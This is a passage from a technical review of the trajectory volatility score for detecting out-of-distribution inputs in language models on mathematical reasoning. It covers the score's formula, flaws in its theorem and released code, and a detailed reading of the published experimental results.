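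*Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to represent reasoning in compressed vectors instead of words. The vectors for two sets of competition mathematics were closely aligned, while those for law-school admission questions pointed away from both, with cosine similarities of −0.28 and −0.35. If ordinary traces behave similarly, output distance could separate logic puzzles from mathematics but would not easily separate one mathematics collection from another. A detector that leaves out the trace and averages only the final answer's tokens would again have only a few digits to work with.

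## Computing a score from the path through the layers

Two problems with the same answer can follow different paths through a model's layers and end at nearly the same final-layer embedding. Distance at the final layer can't capture this difference, but a score that uses every layer might. Wang and colleagues based their substitute for output distance on this idea, which had a precedent in computer vision. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) treats an image's path through a network as a curve and flags images whose curves differ from those typical of the training set. More recently, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* applied similar reasoning to the uncertainty of a model's answers.

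The score published by Wang and colleagues averages hidden states over the positions where the model generates its output, as Saghir notes. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and, in some models, on its place in the text. Two problems with the answer "1" therefore start close together as well as ending close together, and any difference between their paths has to arise in between, as the layers bring in information from the question. This doesn't quite fit the picture Wang and colleagues give, in which the path runs from an input space to an output space and two distant questions converge on one answer. But it is a better reason to examine the path than convergence is, and it fits the finding by Jeong's group that middle layers retain a good deal of context.

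### Early stabilization

The simplest measure of movement between two layers is the total absolute change across all $d$ dimensions of the embedding:

$$\lVert y_l - y_{l-1} \rVert_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} |y_{l,j} - y_{l-1,j}|$$

Wang and colleagues plotted this quantity for Llama2-7B, which they had fine-tuned on arithmetic word problems. For both ID and OOD problems, the embedding changed little until about layer 20 of 32, then changed much more. On ID problems the changes shrank again after a few layers, while on OOD problems they stayed large. Wang and colleagues call this pattern *early stabilization*.

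Their explanation is that the model has largely finished reasoning about a familiar problem by the middle-to-late layers and needs only small adjustments afterwards. On an unfamiliar problem, it hasn't reached an answer by then, so it switches more or less at random to producing some number. The plot is compatible with this explanation but doesn't test it. One could test it by reading a predicted token off each layer and checking whether the prediction settles earlier on ID problems.

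Fine-tuning may also explain the pattern. Training ran for 10,000 steps with eight examples per step on only 360 problems, so the model went through each problem about 220 times. A model trained this heavily may settle early whenever an input resembles its training problems, whether or not it is reasoning. If so, the pattern could be much weaker in a model with lighter fine-tuning, or in one that uses a reference set without fine-tuning.

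### The TV Score step by step

The *trajectory volatility score*, or *TV Score*, turns the path into a single number. The procedure extends the Mahalanobis method from one layer to all of them:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the ID reference examples and compute the average embedding of each output at every layer.
2. For each layer $l$, compute the mean $\mu_l$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_l$ of these embeddings.
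3. For a new input, generate an output and compute its embedding $y_l$ at every layer. Then compute $d_l$, its Mahalanobis distance from the reference set at layer $l$.

4. Average the absolute changes in distance between adjacent layers:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{|d_2 - d_1| + |d_3 - d_2| + \dots + |d_L - d_{L-1}|}{L-1}$$

A higher score means a less familiar example. Here are three made-up outputs in a model with four layers, along with the plain average of their distances:

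| Distances at layers 1 to 4 | Absolute changes | TV Score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 11.5 |
| 10, 12, 11, 30 | 2, 1, 19 | 7.33 | 15.75 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 50 |

The second output gets a high score mainly because of its jump at the last layer. The third gets the lowest possible score, although it is far from the reference set at every layer. Exactly constant distances are unlikely in practice, but an output that stays far away with little fluctuation could still pass as familiar. A builder worried about such cases could use the average distance as a second score.

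Wang and colleagues considered using the total absolute change directly, but were concerned that unusual changes in individual dimensions would have too much influence. Converting each embedding to a distance first reduces this problem in principle, but it also changes what the score measures. If an output's embedding equals the reference mean at every layer, its distances are all 0 and so is its TV Score, however far the mean moves from layer to layer. An embedding can also cross from one side of the mean to the other without affecting the score. In one dimension with variance 1, for example, displacements of 3 and −3 both have a distance of 9.

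Early stabilization is a pattern in the raw changes, so it doesn't by itself imply that OOD examples will have higher TV Scores. The late movement on OOD problems would also have to change their distance from the reference set. A plot of $d_l$ by layer for both groups would be more direct evidence.

The score also depends on distance. If an output's displacement from the mean doubles at every layer, all its distances quadruple, because the Mahalanobis distance here is squared. The distances 10, 12, 11 and 30 become 40, 48, 44 and 120, and the TV Score rises from 7.33 to 29.33, even though the path has the same shape. A good AUROC could come partly from OOD outputs being farther away at some layers, and a comparison with the average distance would help separate the effect of distance from that of the path's shape. The paper's baselines include the distance at the first layer and at the last,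 but not at a middle layer or averaged over layers.

Even familiar outputs score above 0. With Gaussian embeddings in 4,096 dimensions and accurate covariance matrices, a familiar output's distance averages 4,096 and is usually within about 90 of that. Its distances at adjacent layers would differ by about 102 on average if they were independent, and by 0 if they rose and fell by the same amount. Adjacent layers of a real model share much of their content, so the usual difference should be between these values. A TV Score of 40 therefore means little without the scores of held-out familiar examples for comparison.

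### When only the endpoints count

The distances in the first row of the table only rise. In that case every absolute change is an ordinary difference, and the intermediate terms cancel:

$$(d_2 - d_1) + (d_3 - d_2) + (d_4 - d_3) = d_4 - d_1$$

The distances 10, 10, 10, 13 therefore give the same TV Score as 10, 11, 12, 13, and so do 10, 12.8, 12.9, 13. The same cancellation happens when distances only fall. In general, if $B$ is the total movement against the overall direction of change,

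$$\text{TV} = \frac{|d_L - d_1| + 2B}{L - 1}$$

For the distances 10, 12, 11, 30, the overall change is 20. The drop from 12 to 11 adds 2 to the total movement, 1 for the drop and 1 for the rise that makes up for it, so the score is 22 divided by 3. Nearly all of the score comes from the difference between the first and last distances, and the values in between affect it only where the distance reverses direction.

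If the distances mostly rise or mostly fall across the layers, the TV Score reduces to a comparison of the first and last layers, with little information from the layers in between. This matters for mathematical answers because different outputs should be most alike at the first and last layers. If the distances reverse direction often, the score can detect differences that neither of those layers contains. A builder can test whether the intermediate layers improve detection by comparing the TV Score's AUROC with that of $|d_L - d_1|/(L-1)$, which uses only the two endpoints.

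### Differential smoothing

Wang and colleagues also tested a variant called *differential smoothing*, which is meant to reduce the influence of outliers along the trajectory. It replaces the embeddings with the differences between adjacent layers, or with differences of those differences:

$$y_l^{(1)} = y_{l+1} - y_l, \qquad y_l^{(2)} = y_{l+2} - 2y_{l+1} + y_l$$

The number in brackets is the *order*, $k$. Order 0 is the original TV Score. At each order, the method computes a Mahalanobis distance for the differences, then averages the absolute changes in this distance as before. The experiments covered orders 1 to 5.

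Repeatedly taking differences between successive layers removes steady drift but tends to make irregularities more prominent. "Smoothing" is therefore a misleading name for it, and would better describe averaging neighbouring layers. If one coordinate of an embedding has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 at successive layers, its first differences are 1, 1, 1 and its second differences are 0, 0. If the values are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, the second differences are 1, −2, 1, so the outlier affects all three values and is doubled in size in the middle one.

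The reference distribution for the differences also has a problem. To get its covariance matrix, Wang and colleagues add the matrices of the separate layers, with weights 1 and 1 at order 1 and weights 1, 2 and 1 at order 2. At order 1, this is correct only if adjacent layers are independent, but each layer of a language model adds an update to the previous hidden state, so its output depends on that state. Suppose a coordinate has a variance of 1 and the next layer adds an independent update with a variance of 0.01. The difference between the layers has a variance of 0.01, but the formula gives $1 + 1.01 = 2.01$, which is about 200 times too large. The ranking of examples wouldn't change if this factor were the same in every direction, but it will usually vary. At order 2, the weights are wrong even for independent layers. They should be 1, 4 and 1, because doubling a quantity multiplies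 its variance by four.

One can easily account for the dependence between layers by computing the differences for each reference example and estimating their covariance directly.

The results with the published formula were mixed. Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama2-7B and on GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. These are the average AUROCs:

| Model and type of shift | No smoothing | With smoothing |
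|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, far | 0.988 | 0.933 |
| Llama2-7B, near | 0.926 | 0.570 |
| GPT2-XL, far | 0.935 | 0.965 |
| GPT2-XL, near | 0.949 | 0.942 |

The right-hand column reports the highest result among the five smoothing orders, which favors smoothing. Even so, smoothing helped in only one of the four settings and brought Llama2-7B close to chance on near shifts. On SVAMP, a near-shift set of word problems, the model's AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.382. Exceptions included AddSub, the near-shift set on which the original score did worst, where AUROC rose slightly from 0.858 to 0.871. Smoothing of order 1 or 2 usually worked better than higher orders, which Wang and colleagues suggest remove useful information.

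They also suggest that smoothing works better for GPT2-XL because small models have more anomalies in their hidden states. Comparing two models that also differ in age, training data and number of layers isn't enough to confirm this. The unsmoothed score is the sensible default for a new detector. Anyone who tries smoothing should choose the order on separate data, because picking the best of five orders on the test set overstates performance.

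### Does collapse make paths easier to tell apart?

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their method. They claim that pattern collapse, the crowding together of short answers at the final layer, makes trajectories more likely to differ. If this were right, the same crowding that makes output distance ineffective would help a trajectory score.

Their theorem compares two outputs, $i$ and $j$. For each dimension of the embedding, let $V$ be the average absolute change between adjacent layers. According to the theorem, $V_i$ and $V_j$ are more likely to differ when both trajectories end at the same point than when their endpoints vary around that point with a Gaussian distribution. The theorem assumes that the embeddings at different layers are independent and uniformly distributed over all vectors of $d$ real numbers.

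The proof treats each dimension separately and has three steps:

1. Draw a smooth curve through the values at successive layers, and replace the sum of absolute changes with an integral along the curve.
2. Split the curve at its turning points. Between them it only rises or only falls, so only the values at the start, the turning points and the end remain.
3. Collect the starts and turning points of both curves in a vector $x$. Apart from a constant factor, the difference in volatility then has the form

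$$V_i - V_j = a^\top x + c$$

where $a$ is a list of fixed coefficients and $c$ is, up to its sign, the difference between the two endpoints.

The volatilities are equal when $a^\top x = -c$. With collapse, the endpoints are equal and $c = 0$, so the condition becomes $a^\top x = 0$. Wang and colleagues argue that the equation has a larger set of solutions without collapse, which would make equal volatilities more likely in that case.

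The argument fails at several points. First, no uniform distribution over all real numbers exists. It would have to give every interval of length 1 the same probability. The probabilities of the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on would then add up to infinity if that probability were positive, and the total probability would be zero if it were zero, but the total must be 1.

The proof would still fail with a different distribution, because the two solution sets are the same size. With two unknowns, $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 3$ describe parallel lines, and adding 3 to $x_1$ at every point on the first line gives the second. With more unknowns, the solution sets are still parallel and have equal dimension. A line has no area, so any distribution with a density over the plane gives both lines a probability of zero. The two volatilities therefore differ with probability 1 whether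 or not the endpoints collapse, and the strict inequality in the theorem is false.

For detection, the size of the difference matters more than whether it is exactly zero. Here the proof's own assumptions point the other way. If the endpoints are independent of the rest of the path and each has variance $\delta^2$, then

$$\text{Var}(V_i - V_j) = \text{Var}(a^\top x) + 2\delta^2$$

Suppose $a^\top x$ has a variance of 8 and each endpoint has a variance of 1. The difference in volatility between two outputs then has a variance of 10 when the endpoints vary and 8 when they collapse. Under these assumptions, collapse makes the two volatilities more alike.

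The step from a sum to an integral is doubtful too. The supporting lemma divides a fixed interval into more and more slices, so the error shrinks as the number of slices grows. But adding layers to a model lengthens the interval instead of slicing it more finely. One term in the error bound is $K(L-1)^4/(24L^2)$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $K$ bounds the curve's third derivative. With 32 layers this term is about $38K$, and it grows with every further layer. The lemma therefore doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that detection should be more stable in models with more layers. They also cite the better results of GPT2-XL, but without smoothing it did worse than Llama2-7B on far shifts.

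Even a sound theorem of this kind would not support OOD detection in particular, because it applies to any two outputs, including two ID ones. A detector needs ID outputs to differ more from OOD outputs than from each other. The case for the TV Score is therefore empirical. It may still work well for reasons other than the ones its designers proposed, but the theory gives no way to predict which tasks it will suit.

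### From the formula to working code

Anyone who implements the TV Score from the paper has to resolve some inconsistencies first. The formula in the main text averages the absolute changes in distance, while the pseudo-code in the appendix averages the distances themselves. In the table of made-up outputs above, 50, 50, 50, 50 is the most familiar of the three outputs by the formula but the least familiar by the average in the pseudo-code. The pseudo-code also returns scores only for smoothing orders 1 and above, so it would never produce the unsmoothed score.

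The formula is almost certainly the intended version. The instructions for the released code, *Trajectory Volatility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (GitHub account Alsace08), list the second step as "Average of Absolute Value Difference". Saghir also used absolute changes when adapting the score to input tokens.

A smaller discrepancy concerns the last layer. Read literally, the paper's formula starts with the change from layer 0 to layer 1 and omits the change into the final layer. Saghir's version, like the formula given earlier in this section, starts at layer 1 and includes that final change. For the distances 10, 12, 11, 30, omitting the last change would reduce the score from 7.33 to 1.5. Since early stabilization concerns the late layers, a builder should check which changes the code includes.

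A more serious problem is that the formula as printed can't be computed with these reference sets, because the covariance matrix $\Sigma_l$ has no inverse at any layer. Llama2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, and there are only 360 training examples. Using all 600 problems in MultiArith, the collection that supplies the ID data, would still leave at least 3,497 directions with no variance. GPT2-XL, with 1,600 dimensions, has the same problem.

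Saghir reports that the released code avoids the inversion by using only the variance of each coordinate. With $\sigma_{l,j}^2$ for the variance of coordinate $j$ at layer $l$, the distance is

$$d_l = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(\frac{(y_{l,j} - \mu_{l,j})^2}{\sigma_{l,j}^2}\right)^2}$$

This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' statement that the work of fitting grows in proportion to the number of layers, dimensions and examples. That is true if one stores only a variance for each coordinate, but a full covariance matrix has $4{,}096^2$ entries, or about 16.8 million, per layer. Storing these matrices for 32 layers would take over 2 gigabytes at ordinary precision, before any inversion.

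Using separate variances makes it possible to compute the score from 360 examples, but it ignores how coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The full Mahalanobis distance is about 1.05 for a displacement of (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1), where the coordinates move in opposite directions. With separate variances, both displacements have the same distance.

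Saghir points out that the code's formula also differs from the usual distance with a separate variance for each dimension. The usual formula adds up the squared standardized deviations, while the code squares each of those terms again before adding them and then takes a square root. For two four-dimensional outputs with standardized deviations of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0), the usual squared distance is 4 in both cases, but the code's distance is 2 for the first and 4 for the second.

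A single unusual coordinate therefore has more influence on the score, although the conversion to a distance was meant to reduce that kind of influence. In 4,096 dimensions with independent Gaussian coordinates, changing one coordinate to a standardized deviation of 10 raises the usual distance by about 2% and the code's distance by about 35%. This might help detection if unfamiliar problems produce extreme values in a few coordinates, but the published results don't show whether it does. If the released code produced those results, they apply to this modified distance, and a detector with a full covariance matrix could perform differently.

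Anyone who uses the full matrix has to repair it, and software packages do this in different ways. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance* tries a series of small additions to the variances until no direction has a negative variance. AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.mahalanobis* uses a pseudo-inverse. The detectors package offers several shrinkage methods, but by default it uses the ordinary covariance estimate with a regularization constant of 0.000001. With scio, a matrix that has no inverse produces a result full of "not a number" values, so the failure is easy to notice.

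Adding a constant to the variances can create false changes between layers, a problem specific to trajectory scores. Hidden states can be much larger in some layers than in others, so the same constant may greatly affect the distance at one layer and barely affect it at the next. Suppose one direction has a variance of 0.001 at an early layer and 1 at a later one, and an output lies one standard deviation from the mean at both. Its true distance is 1 at each layer. Adding 0.01 to the variances makes the distances 0.09 and 0.99, so the TV Score includes a change of 0.9 caused entirely by the constant. Standardizing the coordinates at each layer before adding the constant largely prevents this.

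The released scripts stop generation after 16 tokens, which is enough for a short answer such as "40.0" but not for a written-out solution, so the published results apply to models that answer immediately. Applying the method to a current reasoning model requires choosing whether to average over the whole trace, its last part or only the final answer, and these choices could produce quite different paths.

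### Summarizing a path with fewer numbers

The covariance problem comes from fitting a distribution to thousands of dimensions at every layer. Saghir avoids it by first reducing each trajectory to nine numbers. Several of them use the average cosine similarity between a token's hidden states at adjacent layers:

$$c_l = \frac{\cos(h_l^1, h_{l+1}^1) + \dots + \cos(h_l^{T-1}, h_{l+1}^{T-1})}{T-1}$$

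The sum leaves out the last token of the input. The cosine is 1 if a layer only lengthens a hidden state and 0 if it turns the state by a right angle. The nine features include the mean and minimum of $c_l$ over all layers, the average turning in the last third of the layers, and its ratio to the turning in the first third. Two others measure how widely the hidden states of different tokens spread at each layer. Another two compare the updates from attention, which moves information between tokens, with those from the layer's other main component, which processes each token separately.

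The detector then computes a single Mahalanobis distance in this nine-dimensional space, with a small constant added to the variances. Even a small reference set is ample for nine dimensions. The method works on the input, so it needs no fine-tuning or generated answer. However, Saghir selected the nine features from 21 candidates using labelled examples, so they may not suit another task.

Unlike the TV Score, these features directly measure changes in direction. A text whose hidden states turn sharply at one layer will have a low minimum cosine, even if its distance from the reference set stays the same. The features also retain some information about where the change happens, while the TV Score gives a jump at layer 3 the same weight as one at layer 30.

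Researchers disagree about whether large or small changes between layers should count as suspicious. D²HScore, a 2025 method for detecting made-up content, includes the largest jump between adjacent layers, computed from the tokens that receive the most attention. According to Saghir, D²HScore treats a larger jump as a sign that the answer is faithful, whereas the TV Score treats large changes as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The two methods have different aims and measure movement differently, so they could both be right. But large movement between layers may occur when a model handles an unfamiliar problem badly or a familiar one thoroughly, and the amount of movement alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

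## What the mathematical-reasoning experiments found

The evidence for the TV Score on mathematics comes from one study with one ID dataset. Wang and colleagues used MultiArith, a collection of 600 arithmetic word problems that typically take two operations. For example, Kaleb fills five bags with cans on Saturday and five more on Sunday, with four cans in each bag, and the solver must find the total. The problems come in blocks of 100, and each block has its own combination of operations, such as addition with multiplication. Wang and colleagues used the first 60 problems of each block for fine-tuning and the last 40 for testing, so the sets of 360 and 240 problems both include every combination.

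The experiments used Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL, each fine-tuned on the 360 problems. GPT2-XL went through each problem about 1,070 times and Llama2-7B about 220 times, so the models differ in amount of fine-tuning as well as in size and age. The far-shift data were five domains of MATH: algebra, geometry, counting and probability, number theory, and precalculus. The near-shift data were five other collections of word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP, AddSub, SingleEq and SingleOp.

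For each OOD dataset, Wang and colleagues drew 240 problems at random, compared them with the 240 MultiArith test problems, and repeated this 1,000 times. They report the average and spread of the results. The fine-tuned model and the ID test problems stayed the same throughout, so the spread reflects only the choice of OOD problems and understates the uncertainty. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.6 from 240 examples of each kind has a standard error of about 0.026, so small differences between weak scores could easily be due to chance.

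### Averages for the two models

The table gives the average AUROC, followed by FPR95 with OOD as the positive class.

| Score | Llama2-7B, far | Llama2-7B, near | GPT2-XL, far | GPT2-XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average softmax probability | 0.787 / 81% | 0.601 / 89% | 0.705 / 78% | 0.671 / 76% |
| Dropout | 0.686 / 87% | 0.523 / 92% | 0.662 / 85% | 0.635 / 78% |
| Perplexity | 0.856 / 53% | 0.594 / 86% | 0.808 / 65% | 0.737 / 72% |
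| Input distance | 0.759 / 68% | 0.603 / 85% | 0.863 / 49% | 0.832 / 53% |
| Output distance | 0.749 / 75% | 0.445 / 86% | 0.780 / 66% | 0.793 / 65% |
| TV Score | 0.988 / 5% | 0.926 / 28% | 0.935 / 24% | 0.949 / 14% |

The TV Score had the best average in all four settings. Its lead was largest on near shifts with Llama2-7B, where no other score exceeded 0.603. On far shifts with the same model, perplexity outperformed both distance scores, the reverse of what Ren's group found for summarization.

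GPT2-XL's output distance reached an AUROC of 0.793 on near shifts, better than perplexity, while Llama2-7B's fell below chance, even though both models learned to answer with short numbers and received the same questions. Overlap caps the AUROC at $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is the share of OOD outputs that overlap with the ID ones, so at most about 41% of GPT2-XL's near-shift outputs overlap completely. How much the outputs crowd together must depend on the model and its fine-tuning as well as on the answers, so counting the tokens in the answers isn't enough to predict whether output distance will fail.

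Input distance was the best of the older scores on GPT2-XL, at 0.863 on far shifts and 0.832 on near ones, but it did poorly on Llama2-7B. Dense outputs can't explain either result, because input distance doesn't use the answer. Wang and colleagues argue that embeddings represent mathematical questions badly, but that should apply to both models.

### Results by dataset

The averages hide some large differences between datasets. These are the AUROCs for the main scores:

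| OOD dataset | Llama2-7B, perplexity | Llama2-7B, input | Llama2-7B, output | Llama2-7B, TV | GPT2-XL, input | GPT2-XL, TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.842 | 0.815 | 0.770 | 0.989 | 0.862 | 0.984 |
| Geometry | 0.887 | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.990 | 0.832 | 0.973 |
| Counting and probability | 0.774 | 0.625 | 0.614 | 0.977 | 0.796 | 0.855 |
| Number theory | 0.839 | 0.844 | 0.702 | 0.984 | 0.894 | 0.930 |
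| Precalculus | 0.941 | 0.756 | 0.870 | 0.998 | 0.929 | 0.932 |
| GSM8K | 0.522 | 0.457 | 0.354 | 0.949 | 0.876 | 0.983 |
| SVAMP | 0.551 | 0.609 | 0.368 | 0.945 | 0.848 | 0.990 |
| AddSub | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.631 | 0.858 | 0.803 | 0.806 |
| SingleEq | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.437 | 0.940 | 0.814 | 0.974 |
| SingleOp | 0.594 | 0.676 | 0.436 | 0.940 | 0.819 | 0.991 |

The below-chance average for Llama2-7B's output distance comes from four of the five near-shift sets. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.354, so the embeddings clearly contained some information about a problem's source, but the score ranked the two sources in the wrong order.

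AddSub, a collection of addition and subtraction problems, was the weakest set for the TV Score on both models. With GPT2-XL, the TV Score's AUROC was about the same as that of input distance (0.806 against 0.803). With Llama2-7B, its AUROC was higher, at 0.858, but its FPR95 was 83%, so catching nearly all AddSub problems would mean flagging most of the familiar ones. Including AddSub raises the average FPR95 on near shifts from 15% to 28%.

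Partial overlap between AddSub and MultiArith could account for both Llama2-7B figures. If 28% of AddSub problems had the same score distribution as MultiArith and the rest all scored higher, the AUROC would be 0.86 and the FPR95 about 82%. Such overlap would be unsurprising, because one of the MultiArith blocks also mixes addition and subtraction. If overlap is the cause, the detector's scores for those problems may be correct and the "OOD" label wrong. However, the same calculation gives an FPR95 of 87% for GPT2-XL, and the actual figure was 52%, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

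### Multiple-choice questions

Wang and colleagues also tested multiple-choice answers, the shortest kind of answer. They used eight high-school subjects from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The subjects were mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, geography, government and politics, psychology, and statistics. In each of eight rounds, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B on one subject as the ID data and treated the other seven as OOD.

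Average softmax probability and perplexity nearly failed at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Input distance roughly matched the TV Score. Those two methods were about equally good at telling mathematics from psychology and physics from politics. The TV Score was better at telling physics from biology and mathematics from statistics, and input distance was better at telling physics from geography. The appendix's description of the TV Score as "comparable to the input embedding method" is more accurate than the main text's claim that it outperforms all the traditional methods here.

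This result supports part of the explanation based on dense outputs, since scores that depend on the answer letter did badly. It doesn't show that someone building a detector needs to track the path through the layers, because school subjects have their own vocabulary, which input distance can use before the model generates anything. The argument for using the TV Score on multiple-choice questions applies mainly to subjects that share vocabulary, such as mathematics and statistics.

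### Hard problems and unfamiliar ones

The near-shift results suggest that the TV Score doesn't respond only to problem difficulty. A score that did could still do well on the far shifts, because competition problems from MATH are much harder than MultiArith problems. But the one-step problems in SingleOp should be easier than the two-step problems in MultiArith, and the TV Score still separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.940 on Llama2-7B and 0.991 on GPT2-XL, about as well as it separated the harder GSM8K problems from MultiArith.

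This also weakens Wang and colleagues' explanation for the score, that the model fails to finish its reasoning on OOD problems and switches to an arbitrary number. It is hard to see why a model that has learned two-step arithmetic would fail to finish a single subtraction. The result fits better with heavy fine-tuning causing early stabilization. Reversing the experiment could rule out difficulty as the reason, if a model fine-tuned on MATH gave MultiArith problems high TV Scores.

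### The capability criterion

The OOD labels also depend partly on difficulty. Wang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no sign of MATH or GSM8K in Llama2's pretraining data, and they point out that OpenAI released GPT2-XL in 2019, two years before those datasets appeared. The release date doesn't rule out pretraining on AddSub, SingleEq or SingleOp, which date from 2014 and 2016. They therefore added their own test and counted a dataset as OOD if the base model couldn't solve it before fine-tuning.

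GPT2-XL solved no problems in any of the ten sets. Llama2-7B solved 6 of 1,187 algebra problems, 13 of 395 AddSub problems, 7 SingleOp problems (about 1%) and none of the 1,318 GSM8K problems. The published table gives a total of 508 problems for SingleOp, although the dataset has 562, and contains a similar error for SingleEq.

These results are too low to be a believable measure of the model's ability. A model that solves a few competition algebra problems should solve more than 1% of one-step arithmetic problems and at least some of GSM8K. The prompt or the scoring is a more likely cause. SingleOp's reference answers have the form "4.0", so a strict comparison would reject a correct "4". A short output limit would also cut off a model that writes out its steps before answering. With either problem, the test would measure whether the base model answers in the expected format, which it had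 not yet learned to do.

Wang and colleagues do not report the base model's result on MultiArith. If the base model also failed there, the criterion would classify the ID data as OOD too. The only clear difference between MultiArith and the other ten datasets is that the model was fine-tuned on MultiArith, so the fine-tuning data better define what is familiar in this experiment.

Newer models make the capability criterion harder to use. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of Llama2-7B, solved 76.6% of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, when its prompt included solved examples of similar difficulty. By that criterion, most of these problems are no longer OOD for Qwen2.5-7B. But someone who has fine-tuned the model to answer simple arithmetic questions may still want to know when a precalculus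 question arrives, even if the model would answer it correctly.

The change also allows a test of the proposed explanation. If OOD problems get high TV Scores because the model can't solve them, a model that can solve them should give them lower scores. If the scores stay high, they reflect something other than failed reasoning. Wang and colleagues couldn't run this comparison because, by their own measure, their two base models solved almost nothing.

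### Sparser states on harder tasks

Jin and colleagues provide more direct evidence that difficulty changes hidden states. They studied the final-layer state of the last input token, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. Their main measure, *Top-k energy*, is the share of the vector's squared length that comes from its largest coordinates:

$$S_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_k} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

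Here $\mathcal{T}_k$ contains the $k$% of coordinates with the largest absolute values. In a vector with ten coordinates, one equal to 3 and nine equal to 1, the squares add up to 18 and the largest contributes 9, so the Top-10% energy is 0.5. If all ten were equal, it would be 0.1. A higher value means a *sparser* state, with more of the energy in a few coordinates.

The September 2026 version of the paper states its finding as "the harder the task, the sparser the representation". The paper is mainly about difficulty, despite its title, and uses OOD inputs as a stand-in for difficulty only in a small controlled experiment. Final-layer states became sparser with harder mathematics problems, more answer options, longer contexts, and contexts that contradicted what the model had learned. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between difficulty and sparsity across the five difficulty levels of MATH-500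 had an absolute value above 0.89.

The relationship is much weaker for individual problems, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. On DeepMath-103K, a large collection of difficulty-rated problems, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% energy was 0.13 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.27 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Difficulty would therefore account for only about 2% and 7% of the variation in sparsity. At layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.09). Sparsity at the final layer may help compare whole datasets, but it would be a poor way to judge a single question.

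Familiarity may still play a part. Jin and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on an artificial network of facts, which let them control which combinations of rules the models saw. In the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, Top-5% energy after 2,500 steps was 29.6% on memorized facts, 29.8% on familiar combinations and 30.1% on OOD ones. These differences are in the expected direction, but half a percentage point is a very small gap for a detector to use. Smaller models showed no clear trend. Jin and colleagues also found that states first became sparser during training and then less sparse as the model mastered the material, which they take as a sign that familiar inputs acquire denser representations.

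These findings suggest one way difficulty could affect the TV Score on far shifts. The distance in Wang's released code gives extra weight to coordinates that are unusually far from their mean. If hard problems concentrate activity in a few coordinates near the end of the model, and those aren't the coordinates that vary most on easy problems, the distance could jump in the last layers. Nobody seems to have tested this, but comparing the TV Score with Top-k energy on the same outputs would be a simple check.

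*At the Edge of Understanding* reports that typos and jailbreak prompts make language models operate on more internal concepts, many of them spurious. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jin and colleagues, because the number of concepts active inside a model is a different quantity from the concentration of activity in its final layer. But "sparser" isn't a safe general description of how models represent OOD text.

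### Answer format, length and style

Reference answers in MultiArith end in a decimal, as in "40.0", while those in GSM8K don't, as in "7425". This difference could help a detector separate the two datasets if its embeddings came from the reference answers. But the method uses the model's own answers, and a model fine-tuned on answers like "40.0" will probably write "7425.0" too. The results also suggest that format isn't the main cause of the separation. In the published examples, SVAMP, SingleEq and SingleOp use the same format as MultiArith, yet on Llama2-7B the TV Score distinguished them from MultiArith about as well as it did GSM8K. The model might still drop the format when a question is unfamiliar enough, which would be a real but superficial sign of unfamiliarity.

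Answer length is harder to rule out as an explanation. An average over more tokens usually varies less, so an answer's length can affect its distance at every layer. If the hidden states varied independently, an average over six tokens would have half the variance of an average over three. Dividing Wang's token counts by the dataset sizes gives about 4.4 tokens per reference answer in algebra and number theory, 5.3 in counting and probability, 5.5 in geometry and 6.2 in precalculus, provided the counts cover the whole sets. Precalculus has the longest answers and the highest TV Score AUROC on Llama2-7B, but counting and probability has the lowest AUROC even though its answers are longer than those in algebra. Five domains are too few to show whether length explains the differences in AUROC, and the generated answers may have differed in length from the reference answers.

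Question length could also affect the input scores. GPT2-XL adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, while Llama2 does not. GPT2-XL's average over a question's tokens therefore contains some information about the question's length. This might explain part of GPT2-XL's advantage in input distance, especially if OOD questions tend to be longer or shorter than those in MultiArith.

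Writing style probably explains part of the far-shift results. MultiArith problems are short stories in plain English, while MATH problems often contain formulas in typesetting code. Of the five MATH examples that Wang and colleagues print, only the counting and probability problem, in which a grandmother gives Amy some cookies, reads like a story. Counting and probability also had the lowest far-shift AUROC for the TV Score, input distance and output distance on both models. One example can't establish a domain's style, but the pattern is consistent with all three scores responding partly to how a question is written.

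The near-shift sets are closer to MultiArith in style, so style is a less obvious explanation for those results, though each collection still has its own authors and phrasing. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a model on the MultiArith blocks with addition and subtraction, then treat the blocks with multiplication as OOD, because the mathematics would change while the stories stayed similar.

### Whether the older distance scores had a fair test

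The reference set contains only 360 examples, compared with 10,000 in Ren's summarization experiment. The distance scores may have failed because so few examples give a poor estimate of what is familiar, not because of anything specific to mathematics. The TV Score did well with the same 360 examples, so a small reference set doesn't hurt every method equally. Repeating the summarization experiment with 360 BBC articles would show how much of the difference between the two studies comes from sample size.

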